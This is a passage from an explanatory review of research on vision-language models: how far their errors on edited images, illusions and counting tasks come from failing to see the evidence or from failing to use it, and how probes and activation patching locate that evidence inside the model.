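The perceptual headroom is 50% and the reasoning headroom is 40%, but the two overlap. Either kind of help alone fixes 25 of the 100 failures, and neither fixes 35. The percentages therefore don't show how many failures perception and reasoning each caused. Suppose the model describes three rows of three chairs but says there are eight chairs. A stronger describer might write "nine chairs", which removes the need to multiply, while a stronger reasoner could multiply correctly from the original description.

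Real results overlap just as much. On MME, Qwen3-VL-2B had a perceptual headroom of 55% and a reasoning headroom of 70%, which add up to 125%. Either kind of help could fix about half of its failures.

Yang and colleagues tested four open models on 17 benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the stronger models. Average perceptual headroom ranged from 43% to 48%, and average reasoning headroom from 33% to 43%. The balance depended on the model as well as the benchmark, so a benchmark's label doesn't show what limits a particular model. On MME, for example, the two Qwen models had more reasoning headroom, while Gemma 3 27B had more perceptual headroom (79% against 51%).

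All four models had more perceptual than reasoning headroom on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark. Yang and colleagues suggest that failures there may not mainly reflect weak reasoning. But about three quarters or more of these failures persisted whichever kind of help the models got, so most remain unexplained. The models may have needed both kinds of help at once, or the descriptions may have left out something the question required.

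The counting rules also favor perception. The tested model has four chances to fix a failure, because it can use each stronger model's description with or without the image. The reasoning measure allows two, one for each stronger model. Random guessing among four options would give at least one right answer 68% of the time in four independent tries, but 44% of the time in two. Models don't guess every time, but this difference could account for some of the extra perceptual headroom. Some results also rest on few failures, because the researchers used 200 questions per benchmark. Qwen3-VL-4B gets about 92% of ScienceQA right, which would leave about 16 failures to analyze.

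Unlike Weng and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that models did about as well from their own descriptions as from the images. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues asked for everything visible in an image, mostly on standard benchmarks, while Weng and colleagues asked for the exact properties that their questions tested. A model's own descriptions may help mainly when they state information that it would otherwise not use.

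### Whether training improves perception and reasoning equally

Supplying correct perception also lets researchers track perception and reasoning separately during training. Wu, Lin and colleagues did this with two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (May 2026). Post-training is the further training a model receives after learning from a large, general dataset.

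The models learned to solve Sudoku puzzles and to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a color. They had to transcribe the picture as a grid of digits or a list of connections before solving the puzzle. The researchers measured perception by checking the transcription. To measure reasoning, they gave the model the correct transcription and had it continue, with the image still available.

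Perception and reasoning both started near zero. After training on worked examples, reasoning accuracy rose by 44 to 68 points across the two models and tasks. On Sudoku, perception accuracy rose by only 9.8 points for Qwen and 0.2 for InternVL. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, also improved reasoning more than perception.

The causes differed between training on worked examples and reinforcement learning. In the worked examples, the transcription made up less than 3% of the text, so it contributed little to what the model learned. Giving it more weight raised Qwen's overall accuracy on graph coloring from 9.8% to 21.0%, and automatically balancing it against the rest of the text raised accuracy to 25.0%. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended on the final answer, whose correctness correlated more strongly with correct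 reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) than with correct perception (0.34 to 0.43). Extra weight on the transcription made results worse, but adding a reward for accurate transcription raised overall accuracy by 2 to 6 points in three of the four combinations of model and task and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. A transcription counted as correct only if it was entirely right, so small errors were penalized as heavily as in the scoring of long lists. A model that read each square with 97% accuracy, with independent errors, would transcribe 8.5% of 81-square Sudoku grids perfectly. Perception may therefore have improved more than these scores suggest, although the models still needed an accurate grid to solve the puzzle.

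Yang and colleagues found a similar imbalance on standard benchmarks. Reinforcement learning helped less where a model had more room to improve in perception. It raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 30.3% to 37.1% on MATH-Vision, a mathematics benchmark, but only from 24.8% to 25.7% on PerceptionBench. The scores rose further, to 40.5% and 27.9%, when the model was trained so that its weaker attempts at a question attended to the same parts of the image as its best attempt.

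Text replacement can also select training data for perception. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, generated questions from detailed captions and kept those that a model answered correctly from the caption but not from the image. This isolates perception fairly well, because the answers were in the captions and the questions required little inference. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on these questions and then on reasoning raised its score from 70.9% to 74.5% on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, and from 50.9% to 56.1% on the mathematics benchmark We-Math.

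*From Seeing to Thinking* also reports that training in stages works better than mixing all the data, with a gain of about 1.5 points in mathematical reasoning for Qwen3-VL-8B. But the researchers trained the vision encoder in the staged version and kept it fixed in the mixed one, so the advantage may come from training the encoder rather than from teaching perception first.

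## Images that contradict what the model knows

A picture of a dog with five legs can test whether a model counts legs or recalls that dogs have four. A model that counts will say five, while one that recalls will say four. A photograph of an ordinary dog can't distinguish them because both would say four. Researchers call the five-legged picture a counterfactual image, which is one they have edited or generated so that the right answer differs from the original image's or from common knowledge.

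The wrong answers are more informative too. A model that just counts badly should give various wrong numbers, while one that relies on a language prior should keep giving the familiar number. A familiar answer doesn't prove a use failure, though, because the model may have missed the extra leg.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

*VLind-Bench* and ViLP also use images that contradict expectations, but their questions often name the subject or hint at the expected answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They prepared 464 pictures of seven kinds, each in three sizes, and tested five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five had correctly answered every question about the unaltered versions, so they knew the subjects and the usual counts.

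| Task | Right answers | Familiar but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of an animal with one extra | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Count the parts of an altered car or shoe logo | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Count the stars or stripes on an altered flag | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Count the pieces on an altered chessboard | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Count the rows or columns of an altered game board | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Judge an optical illusion, original or altered | 50.9% | 49.1% |
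| Count the shapes in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers were wrong but would have been right for the familiar version of the image. The illusions raise the average because they include unaltered versions and need only a yes or no answer. Without the illusions, the average would be 11.4%.

People who saw an edited animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.8% of the time. When they saw it for only a fifth of a second, they were correct 50.0% of the time, and 34.4% of their answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People who get only a brief look therefore make the same kind of mistake as the models, though much less often.

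The patterned grids show that a model's expectations don't have to come from stored knowledge. The researchers invented these patterns, so no model could have memorized them, yet 56% of the wrong answers matched what the surrounding cells would lead a viewer to expect.

To find out what triggers the familiar answer, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues cut the relevant objects out of the photographs and changed or removed the surroundings in the diagrams. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and familiar wrong answers fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. Only about half of the familiar answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones. The rest were replaced by other wrong answers, which rose from about 7% to 27%, so many models still couldn't count correctly without the original background. Cutting out an object also makes it easier to find, so some of the gain may come from better perception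 rather than a weaker prior.

Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by just 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by just 2.7. When shown the original and edited images of an animal side by side and asked whether it had the same number of legs in both, the models correctly answered no only 11.8% of the time.

### Results on newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5, released later in 2025, scored 30.7% on the same test. It counted chess pieces well (84.7%) but still got only 4.8% of the animals right.

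In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8. They used 554 pairs of generated pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Each question had four answer options, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning for the main test.

The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, below the much smaller open model Gemma 4 31B, at 64.6%. The 49.5% doesn't measure how much models have improved since 2025, because the two tests use different pictures and question formats.

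On edited pictures, 77% of the wrong answers were the familiar count. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have spread the wrong answers over different numbers. That doesn't follow when a part has been added, because a model that misses one extra leg will arrive at the familiar count.

Errors on pictures with parts removed are better evidence of a prior than errors on pictures with parts added. If a model answers that a three-legged dog has four legs, its count includes a leg that isn't there, which is hard to explain as an oversight. Models gave the familiar count for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Counting ability also matters, since accuracy on edited pictures was 69% when the right answer was two and only 20% when it was seven or more.

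Three changes helped a little:

- **Blurring:** The researchers blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognize. Accuracy on edited pictures rose by 4.3 points.
- **A warning:** They told the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. This also added 4.3 points.
- **Reasoning:** Turning on reasoning in four of the open models added 3.8 points.

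Replacing a name in the question, such as "parrot", with "animal" made almost no difference. The models could recognize the parrot from the picture, and that seems to have been enough for them to recall the usual count.

### Illusions with a different answer

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look different because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. If a model answers that the two are the same size, the answer may come from an accurate comparison or from memorized information about the illusion. To find out which, researchers can draw the two circles at different sizes. People easily see the difference if it is large enough, but a model that relies on memorized information will still answer that the circles are the same size.

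Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a test called VI-Probe from 27 illusions of size, color and orientation. They altered each illusion at ten strengths and made matched controls without the part that causes the illusion, such as the rings of circles around the two circles being compared. If a model can tell that the two circles differ in the control but not in the illusion, the familiar pattern must be affecting its answer.

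Every picture came with two opposite questions, such as whether the circles are the same and whether they are different. A model's polarity-flip consistency is the share of pictures on which it gives opposite answers. Its template fixation index is the remaining share, on which it gives the same answer to both questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions on 46.8% of pictures, so many of its errors came from mishandling the question. GPT-5 gave opposite answers on 92.3% of pictures, but both answers were right on only 61.2% of all pictures and both were wrong on the other 31.1%.

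The main measure compares how much accuracy falls between original and altered pictures, with and without the illusion:

R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered illusions| / |accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls|

An R above 1 means that altering the picture lowers a model's performance more when the illusion is present. The published formula adds 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The table shows five of the 15 models. A model gets credit only if it answers both opposite questions correctly.

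| | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% | 30.3% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that models repeat the familiar answer for different reasons. They attribute GPT-5's errors to memory overriding vision, Claude Opus 4.1's to competition between the two, and the Qwen models' to limits in visual processing.

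The evidence that GPT-5 relied on memorized answers is strong. Adding the illusion to a control lowered its score by only 5 points when the famous answer was right, but by 48 points when it was wrong. For Claude Opus 4.1, adding the illusion lowered the score by about 21 points in both cases. Memory may have competed with vision, or the surrounding shapes may have made the comparison harder. The Qwen models did badly on altered controls, which had no illusion, so poor perception is a likely cause, though a habit of answering "same" would have a similar effect.

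R can also be low because a model did poorly on the original illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 22.4% on them, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and its R of 0.13 isn't evidence that it resists illusions.

The researchers then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on altered pictures but fell by 84 points on the originals. Sun, Li and colleagues interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. But accurate visual analysis would also have produced correct answers on the originals. GPT-5 may have changed its default answer from "same" to "different", or the illusions may have fooled it as they fool people.

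A method called Concept Hacking applies the same idea to general rules about the world. In one example from *Evaluating Vision Language Models Through Concept Hacking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model sees a bridge that seems to narrow with distance and must recognize that its width is constant. In the altered picture, the bridge actually narrows. The researchers tested 209 models on 45 such pairs, and none performed nearly as well as people.

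*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) credits a model with understanding if it gets both pictures right, and assumes it used a shortcut if it gets only the normal one right. If a model gets the normal picture wrong, the paper assumes it lacks the concept, even if it gets the altered one right, because a mistaken belief can produce the right answer once the truth is reversed. Most models did better than chance on both kinds of picture, and larger models weren't reliably better. However, a model that fails only the altered picture may understand perspective but miss the visual cues that the bridge narrows, so this failure doesn't prove that it used a shortcut.

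### Comparing the answer with what the model saw

*See, Think, Use*, from November 2026, checks whether a model detected the fifth leg in the same picture where it answered "four", which none of the tests above does. The method is to ask the model two extra questions, which requires no access to its internals.

The researchers measure perception by asking the model to draw a box around every instance of the thing in question. On a counting question, the boxes count as correct if their number matches the true count. They reason that a model can produce the number four from memory, but it has to place each box somewhere in the picture.

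To measure thinking, the study replaces the image with a correct text description. For the edited pictures from Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, the description says that someone altered the image and gives the new count. The test is easy because the model only has to repeat the number, but it checks whether the model will accept an unusual count. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, the two main models in the study, both passed every time.

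Each question then falls under one of five outcomes, depending on the boxes, the description and the original answer. The table shows the share of each outcome for 332 counting questions on edited pictures, answered with few visual tokens and no chain-of-thought.

| Outcome | Boxes | Answer from description | Answer from picture | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Right | Not needed | Right | 2.1% | 0.9% |
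| Right without seeing | Wrong | Not needed | Right | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| Seen but not used | Right | Right | Wrong | 26.5% | 3.6% |
| Thinking error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Seeing error | Wrong | Not needed | Wrong | 69.3% | 88.6% |

Seeing errors were the most common kind for both models, but Qwen also often failed to use what it saw. It boxed the right number of parts in 28.6% of the pictures, but answered correctly in only about one in fourteen of those cases (2.1% of all questions).

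The size of a group therefore doesn't show which repair would help most. If Qwen drew the right boxes on every picture but used them as rarely as before, it would still answer only about 7% of the questions correctly. If it always answered from the boxes it already draws, it would get about 29% right.

The researchers measure this problem separately with a score called USE:

USE = Pr[C(v) ≠ C(v′) | A(v) ≠ A(v′)]

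v is the edited picture, v′ is the original, C is the model's answer, and A is its set of boxes. The vertical bar means "given that". USE is the probability that the answer changes between the two pictures, given that the model's own boxes changed.

Suppose a model draws four boxes on a normal pig and five on an edited one. The pair counts toward USE because the number of boxes changed. If the model still answers "four" for both pigs, it failed to use what it saw. A pair with four boxes on each pig doesn't count, because nothing shows that the model detected the edit.

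The measure doesn't require an answer key for image pairs because it compares the model only with itself, so a high score doesn't mean the answers are right. For example, a model would count as using its boxes if its answer changed from four to seven when the number of boxes changed from four to five.

| | Direct answer | With chain-of-thought | After drawing boxes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.9% | 13.6% | 60.9% |
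| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.6% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 19.6% | Not tested | 65.2% |

When Qwen3-VL-8B detected a difference on these pictures, its answer changed only 10.9% of the time. Inaccurate boxes don't explain this, because the figure was even lower, 6.3%, for pairs where both sets of boxes were right. On pictures from BEAF, where the edit removes an object, the same model's score was about 92%. So its answers fail to reflect its perception when that perception conflicts with a strong expectation, not in general.

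Chain-of-thought hardly helped, but putting the model's own boxes in the prompt before the question raised USE to 60.9%. This is strong evidence of a use failure, because the model produced the boxes itself.

### Why a gray image misleads

Replacing the edited pictures with plain gray ones changed 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. Someone who ran only this check would conclude that the model was using the picture to count.

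The models used the picture mainly to recognize the subject. Qwen gave the familiar count for 16.6% of the questions without an image and for 75.9% with the edited picture. InternVL's share rose from 6.6% to 63.6%. The question refers only to "this animal", so the model needs the picture to identify the animal and recall how many legs it usually has. A picture of a pig cues the answer "four", and a gray image removes both that cue and the evidence of a fifth leg.

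Testing with a gray image in place of the picture also gives the wrong order for which of the two kinds of question relies more on the picture. The gray image changed only 50.3% of Qwen's answers on BEAF, even though the model usually followed what it saw there. BEAF's questions have yes or no answers, so a model's guess without the picture will often match its answer with the picture. Comparing the model's answers on an original picture and an edited version avoids both problems, because the subject stays recognizable while the relevant detail changes.

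The term "language prior" also doesn't quite fit these errors. The expected answer may come from knowledge the model learned from text, but here the picture triggers it. So showing that a model can't guess the answer from the question alone doesn't rule out this kind of error.

### Which kind of help works

If the diagnosis is right, the best remedy should depend on the task. The researchers compared two remedies for Qwen3-VL-8B. One raised the number of visual tokens from at most 256 to between 1,024 and 2,560, and the other used chain-of-thought with a vote among five attempts.

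| | Neither | More visual tokens | Chain-of-thought | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects in large images) | 59.2% | 82.7% | 58.1% | 82.7% |
| MathVerse (geometry problems) | 54.1% | 56.2% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| BEAF subset (whether an object is present) | 84.1% | 86.5% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| Edited pictures (counting) | 4.2% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 10.8% |

More visual tokens added 23.5 points on V*, where the model has to see something small, but only 2.1 on MathVerse. Chain-of-thought added 18.4 points on MathVerse and nothing on V*. Chain-of-thought also made the model worse on BEAF, which tests it on images with objects removed. The model often inferred from the rest of the scene that a removed object was still there, such as a horse under a mounted police officer.

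The diagnosis also works for individual questions. The researchers gave more visual tokens to questions where the boxes were wrong and chain-of-thought to those where the model failed to answer correctly from the description. On MathVerse, they also added visual tokens when the model could solve a problem from a correct description but not from its own. Qwen scored 80.6% on V* and 72.0% on MathVerse. Swapping the two kinds of help lowered the scores to 58.6% and 56.0%. These results support the diagnosis, but the method isn't yet practical because the researchers used the answer key to decide which kind of help each question needed.

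Neither kind of help did much for the edited pictures. Drawing boxes first raised Qwen's accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8% with the larger number of visual tokens, but it lowered InternVL's from 10.5% to 7.2%. InternVL's answers followed its boxes more often, but only 13% of its boxes on these pictures were right.

Wrong boxes can also lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right. On BEAF, Qwen sometimes drew a box where an object had been removed. It still answered correctly in 46.7% of those cases when asked directly, but in none of them when given its own box first.

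Telling a model to look for each part does little to improve its count. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues asked their five models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then answer. Accuracy on the edited animals rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. Moondream, a small model trained to point at things, got 74.4% right when it returned only a list of locations and the researchers counted the entries. The model therefore couldn't replace the count with a familiar number. But its training probably also made it better at finding legs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

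Tools that let a model inspect the picture can help only if the model uses them. OpenAI's o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures but did so for only 30% of the questions. Even when it used its tools on a picture of an animal, it counted the legs correctly 8.3% of the time.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models boxes and outlines around the altered part of the image, as well as crops and enlarged views of it, without any text that revealed the answer. Crops and enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models improved little or got worse. Making the evidence easier to see therefore doesn't ensure that a model will use it. The prompts also mentioned the usual answer before asking the question, which makes this a harder test than a neutral question.

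### How far these results reach

Most of the detailed evidence about use failures in *See, Think, Use* comes from two small open models. "Seen but not used" covers 26.5% of Qwen's answers on the edited pictures but only 3.6% of InternVL's. Qwen3-VL-32B also had a low USE score, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models, though this larger model is from the same family as Qwen3-VL-8B. *CounterCount* found that newer and larger models also favor the familiar count, but it didn't compare each answer with the model's own boxes, so its results don't show how often those models had seen the edit.

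Boxes are also an imperfect measure of seeing. On V*, InternVL's boxes were right for only 0.5% of the questions, yet it answered 52.9% of them correctly, compared with 35.1% without an image. With more visual tokens, it answered 69.6% correctly, but only 2.1% of its boxes were right. It must often have seen objects that it couldn't box accurately. Many of its "seeing errors" on the edited pictures may therefore be errors in drawing boxes.

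A prior can affect the boxes too. Given an image of a five-legged animal, a model with a prior toward four legs may stop after drawing four boxes, and the counting test would record a seeing error even though the prior caused it. The test can also miss a seeing error, because it checks the number of boxes and not their positions. A model that draws four boxes on legs and one on the tail would pass. Evidence from inside the network can help with these cases, since it doesn't depend on the model's ability to report what is in the image.

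Edited pictures are also rare in ordinary use, where relying on the familiar answer is often sensible. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 really shows five legs, and a model misreads the number 5% of the time, always confusing four with five. When it seems to see five legs, the chance that there really are five is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.2%

When an animal in an unedited photo seems to have a fifth leg, the extra leg is far more likely to be a shadow or a tail, so "four" is the better answer. A low score on edited images is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will miscount the legs of real animals.

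The same habit is a problem when someone uses a model to find exceptions, such as a defective product, a counterfeit logo or an unusual medical scan. In one test, Sun, Tu and colleagues replaced the tumor region in brain scans with the same region from a different type of scan. A model that relies on the overall look of the scan will miss the mismatch it is supposed to find.

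## Looking inside the model for evidence it does not use

Asking a model to draw boxes shows only what it can express in its output. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look for the evidence in its activations, the vectors it computes between the image and the answer.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from these activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has registered the color of a banana. They run it on many pictures of blue and yellow bananas and save the activation h from one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

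p(blue) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for blue bananas and close to 0 for yellow ones. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe then classifies new pictures correctly, the activation contains information about color. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who introduced it in 2016 for networks that classify images.

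Good controls rule out other explanations for a probe's success. Training the probe on shuffled labels shows what it would score by chance. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained probes to locate points in charts, then tested them on combinations of x and y coordinates that were missing from the training set.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 vision encoders with probes that received the average of all patch vectors, and it warns that a low score doesn't prove the information is absent. Averaging can hide a detail that appears in only one patch.

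A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers make a causal intervention, changing an activation to see whether the answer changes. They may remove the output of one component (ablation) or copy an activation from a run on one image into a run on another (activation patching).

Many interventions target attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Evidence must pass through these heads to get from the visual tokens to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

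### Encoders that do better than the full model

If a probe on the vision encoder solves a task that the full model fails, the encoder has kept the necessary detail. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) trained probes for two simple tasks involving overlapping circles and line charts. The probes scored at least 99.47% on the encoder's output and 99.58% on the connector's, while the two full models did worse. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well models estimate the slant of a textured surface. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder recovered 83% of the variation in physical slant and classified the direction of curvature correctly 96% of the time, so the paper attributes the full model's failures to the language side.

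These comparisons favor the probe because it trains on labeled examples of a single task, while the full model has to infer from the question which of thousands of visual properties are relevant. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, also put probes on the connector and on the language model's output, which helps show where information becomes harder to recover.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* makes a different comparison, between a probe and changes in the model's answer. The study blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next token changed:

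VSI = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / p′(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with the clean image, and p′(t) is its probability with the blurred one. A value near zero means the blur hardly affected the output. Across six open models and three benchmarks, the value was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of questions.

The study then took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B scored below this threshold. Probes on the six models' own encoders distinguished blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' preferred next token changed on only 2% to 11% of the images. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. However, a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, which would still produce a gap of 39 to 48 points.

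The probe also detects blur, not the answer to the question. A blurred spoon may still be recognizable as a spoon, in which case the answer shouldn't change. Many of the answers that were insensitive to blur were correct. Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% on the 20% of POPE questions where it was least sensitive to blur. On MMVP, its error rate was 15% on the least sensitive questions and 25% on the most sensitive ones. The study shows that encoders register changes that don't affect the model's answer, but it doesn't show how often the answer should have changed.

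### Bananas that are blue

To find cases where a model fails to use what it sees, a probe has to read the property that the question asks about. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used such a probe on ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, with 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. The models favored the color shown over the usual one in 58% to 96% of the pictures.

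Probes could identify the color early in the language model. A tenth of the way through the layers, their AUC was above 0.86 in every model, and by the middle it was above 0.99. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to favor the color shown or the usual one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models saw the color but failed at arbitration, the choice between visual evidence and a prior.

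The probes support this conclusion better than the intervention does. For each picture, the researchers replaced the activations of every token at one layer with those from a run on the ordinary version, such as a yellow banana. Between 60% and 84% of answers then changed from the color shown to the usual one. But after the replacement, the later layers compute what they would for a yellow banana, so "yellow" is the expected answer, and the result doesn't show why a model calls a blue banana yellow.

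Patching only the visual tokens had nearly the same effect as patching all the tokens in most models, while patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. At that layer, the color information was still mainly in the visual tokens and hadn't yet reached the answer position.

The researchers also tried to correct the failures by adding a direction to the activations that pushed the model toward the color shown. At the best settings, accuracy in three models rose by only 1.4 to 3.8 points, which left most of the errors in place. InternVL2 had the largest gain, from 83.6% to 87.4%.

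### When the evidence reaches the answer

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the harder problem of counting altered parts, using the edited pictures from Vo, Nguyen and colleagues. They trained a separate probe at each layer to read a count from one to nine at the answer position. In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a probe at some intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7B version, the share was 62.5%. These figures include only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out data.

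If so, about half or more of these errors would be use failures, but the probes may not be detecting a count. Every edited animal has exactly one extra leg, so a probe could output "five" by recognizing a four-legged animal and detecting traces of editing, even if nothing in the activations represents five legs. These probes were small neural networks, which can combine such clues more easily than a linear probe can.

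The intervention used 197 pairs of original and edited pictures. On the original pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave 138 correct answers, and it repeated 131 of them on the edited versions. The researchers ran the model on each original picture but replaced the activation at the answer position with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. They measured the change in

margin = score of the true count − score of the familiar count

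where "true" refers to the edited picture. Replacing activations in the middle layers had little effect. The average change jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 of 36, mostly during that layer's attention step, and reached 0.301 at the output.

Some increase was inevitable, since replacing the last activation reproduces the model's output for the edited picture. The abrupt jump and the small final value are the informative parts. Because the scores are logarithmic, a change of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by only about 1.35 (e^0.301), so the extra leg has hardly any influence on the model's answer.

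The timing also explains why patching at the answer position worked here but changed almost none of the answers in the banana study. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) patched the image positions and the answer position in eleven open models. The visual evidence was at the image positions in early layers and reached the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. Intervening at the answer position before that point should have little effect.

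### Heads that favor the image or stored knowledge

Removing individual attention heads can show which ones influence whether a model answers from the image or from prior knowledge. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They showed each model a recolored object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what color the object was in the picture or what color such objects usually are.

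The models had more trouble ignoring the picture than seeing it. They correctly answered 86% to 96% of the questions about the picture, but only 18% to 56% of those about the usual color. A small group of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, supported the answers from stored knowledge. The researchers removed these heads and tested each model on pictures for which it had originally answered both questions correctly. After the removal, 68% to 96% of answers about the usual color switched to the color shown, while at most 7.5% of answers about the picture changed.

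These models seem to follow the image by default, and answering from memory takes additional mechanisms. But the heads retrieved the usual color when the question was about the usual color. The experiment doesn't show that the same heads cause a model to call a blue banana yellow when the question is about the picture, because the researchers excluded pictures where the model made that mistake.

Vankadaru and DuTell studied cases where a model wrongly answers from stored knowledge instead of the image, such as saying that the bird on a pirate's shoulder is a parrot when the picture shows an eagle. They selected the 20 heads in each model that contributed most to the answer supported by the image. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) had already found that some heads push answers toward the image and others toward stored knowledge, and that changing these heads could shift answers in either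 direction.

Removing the 20 heads changed 4% to 25% of correct answers to the ones expected from prior knowledge in seven of the eight kinds of architecture. Strengthening them corrected only 12% to 33% of the wrong answers in nine models. On a second set of images, from ViLP, strengthening them worked better than strengthening random heads in only five of the nine models, and it turned more correct answers wrong than the researchers' limit allowed. The heads were also active when the image agreed with prior knowledge, so they seem to be part of the ordinary route for visual evidence rather than a special circuit for conflicts.

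The quality of the evidence also affected which answer won. Vankadaru and DuTell modeled the choice as

log-odds of the image's answer = a log τ − bπ + c

where τ is the clarity of the image and π is the strength of the prior, measured by asking the question without an image. The weights a and b were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models, so a blurrier image or a stronger prior made the model less likely to follow the image. But the two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the variation on new items. Sharpening the unexpected object in a clear image didn't help, whereas restoring it in a badly blurred one raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 points. A use failure can therefore depend partly on how well the model sees.

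### Attention to the right place

Researchers can also record which parts of the image a model's heads attend to. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the image. Deep layers gave more attention to that part than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly.

The researchers then darkened the areas of the image that received little attention and asked the question again. Across eight models and four tests, accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points. Telling a model to look at the evidence changed its accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

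Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models perceived the evidence but didn't use it. But the four tests mostly involve reading text in documents and photographs, and a model can attend to a line of small print and still misread a digit. Darkening the rest of the page may also make that line easier to read.

Because of technical problems, the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to choose which areas to darken for the LLaVA and InternVL models. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, therefore doesn't show that LLaVA had found the evidence itself. The Qwen and Gemma models, which used attention maps from their own families, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

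*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared the attention heads that causally affect a model's description of a comic strip with a published list of heads that attend to the panel being described. The list included most of the heads that read the panel, but few of those that handled later steps. Only 4 of the 16 heads that relayed the information were in the list's top 100.

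### Detail lost before and inside the language model

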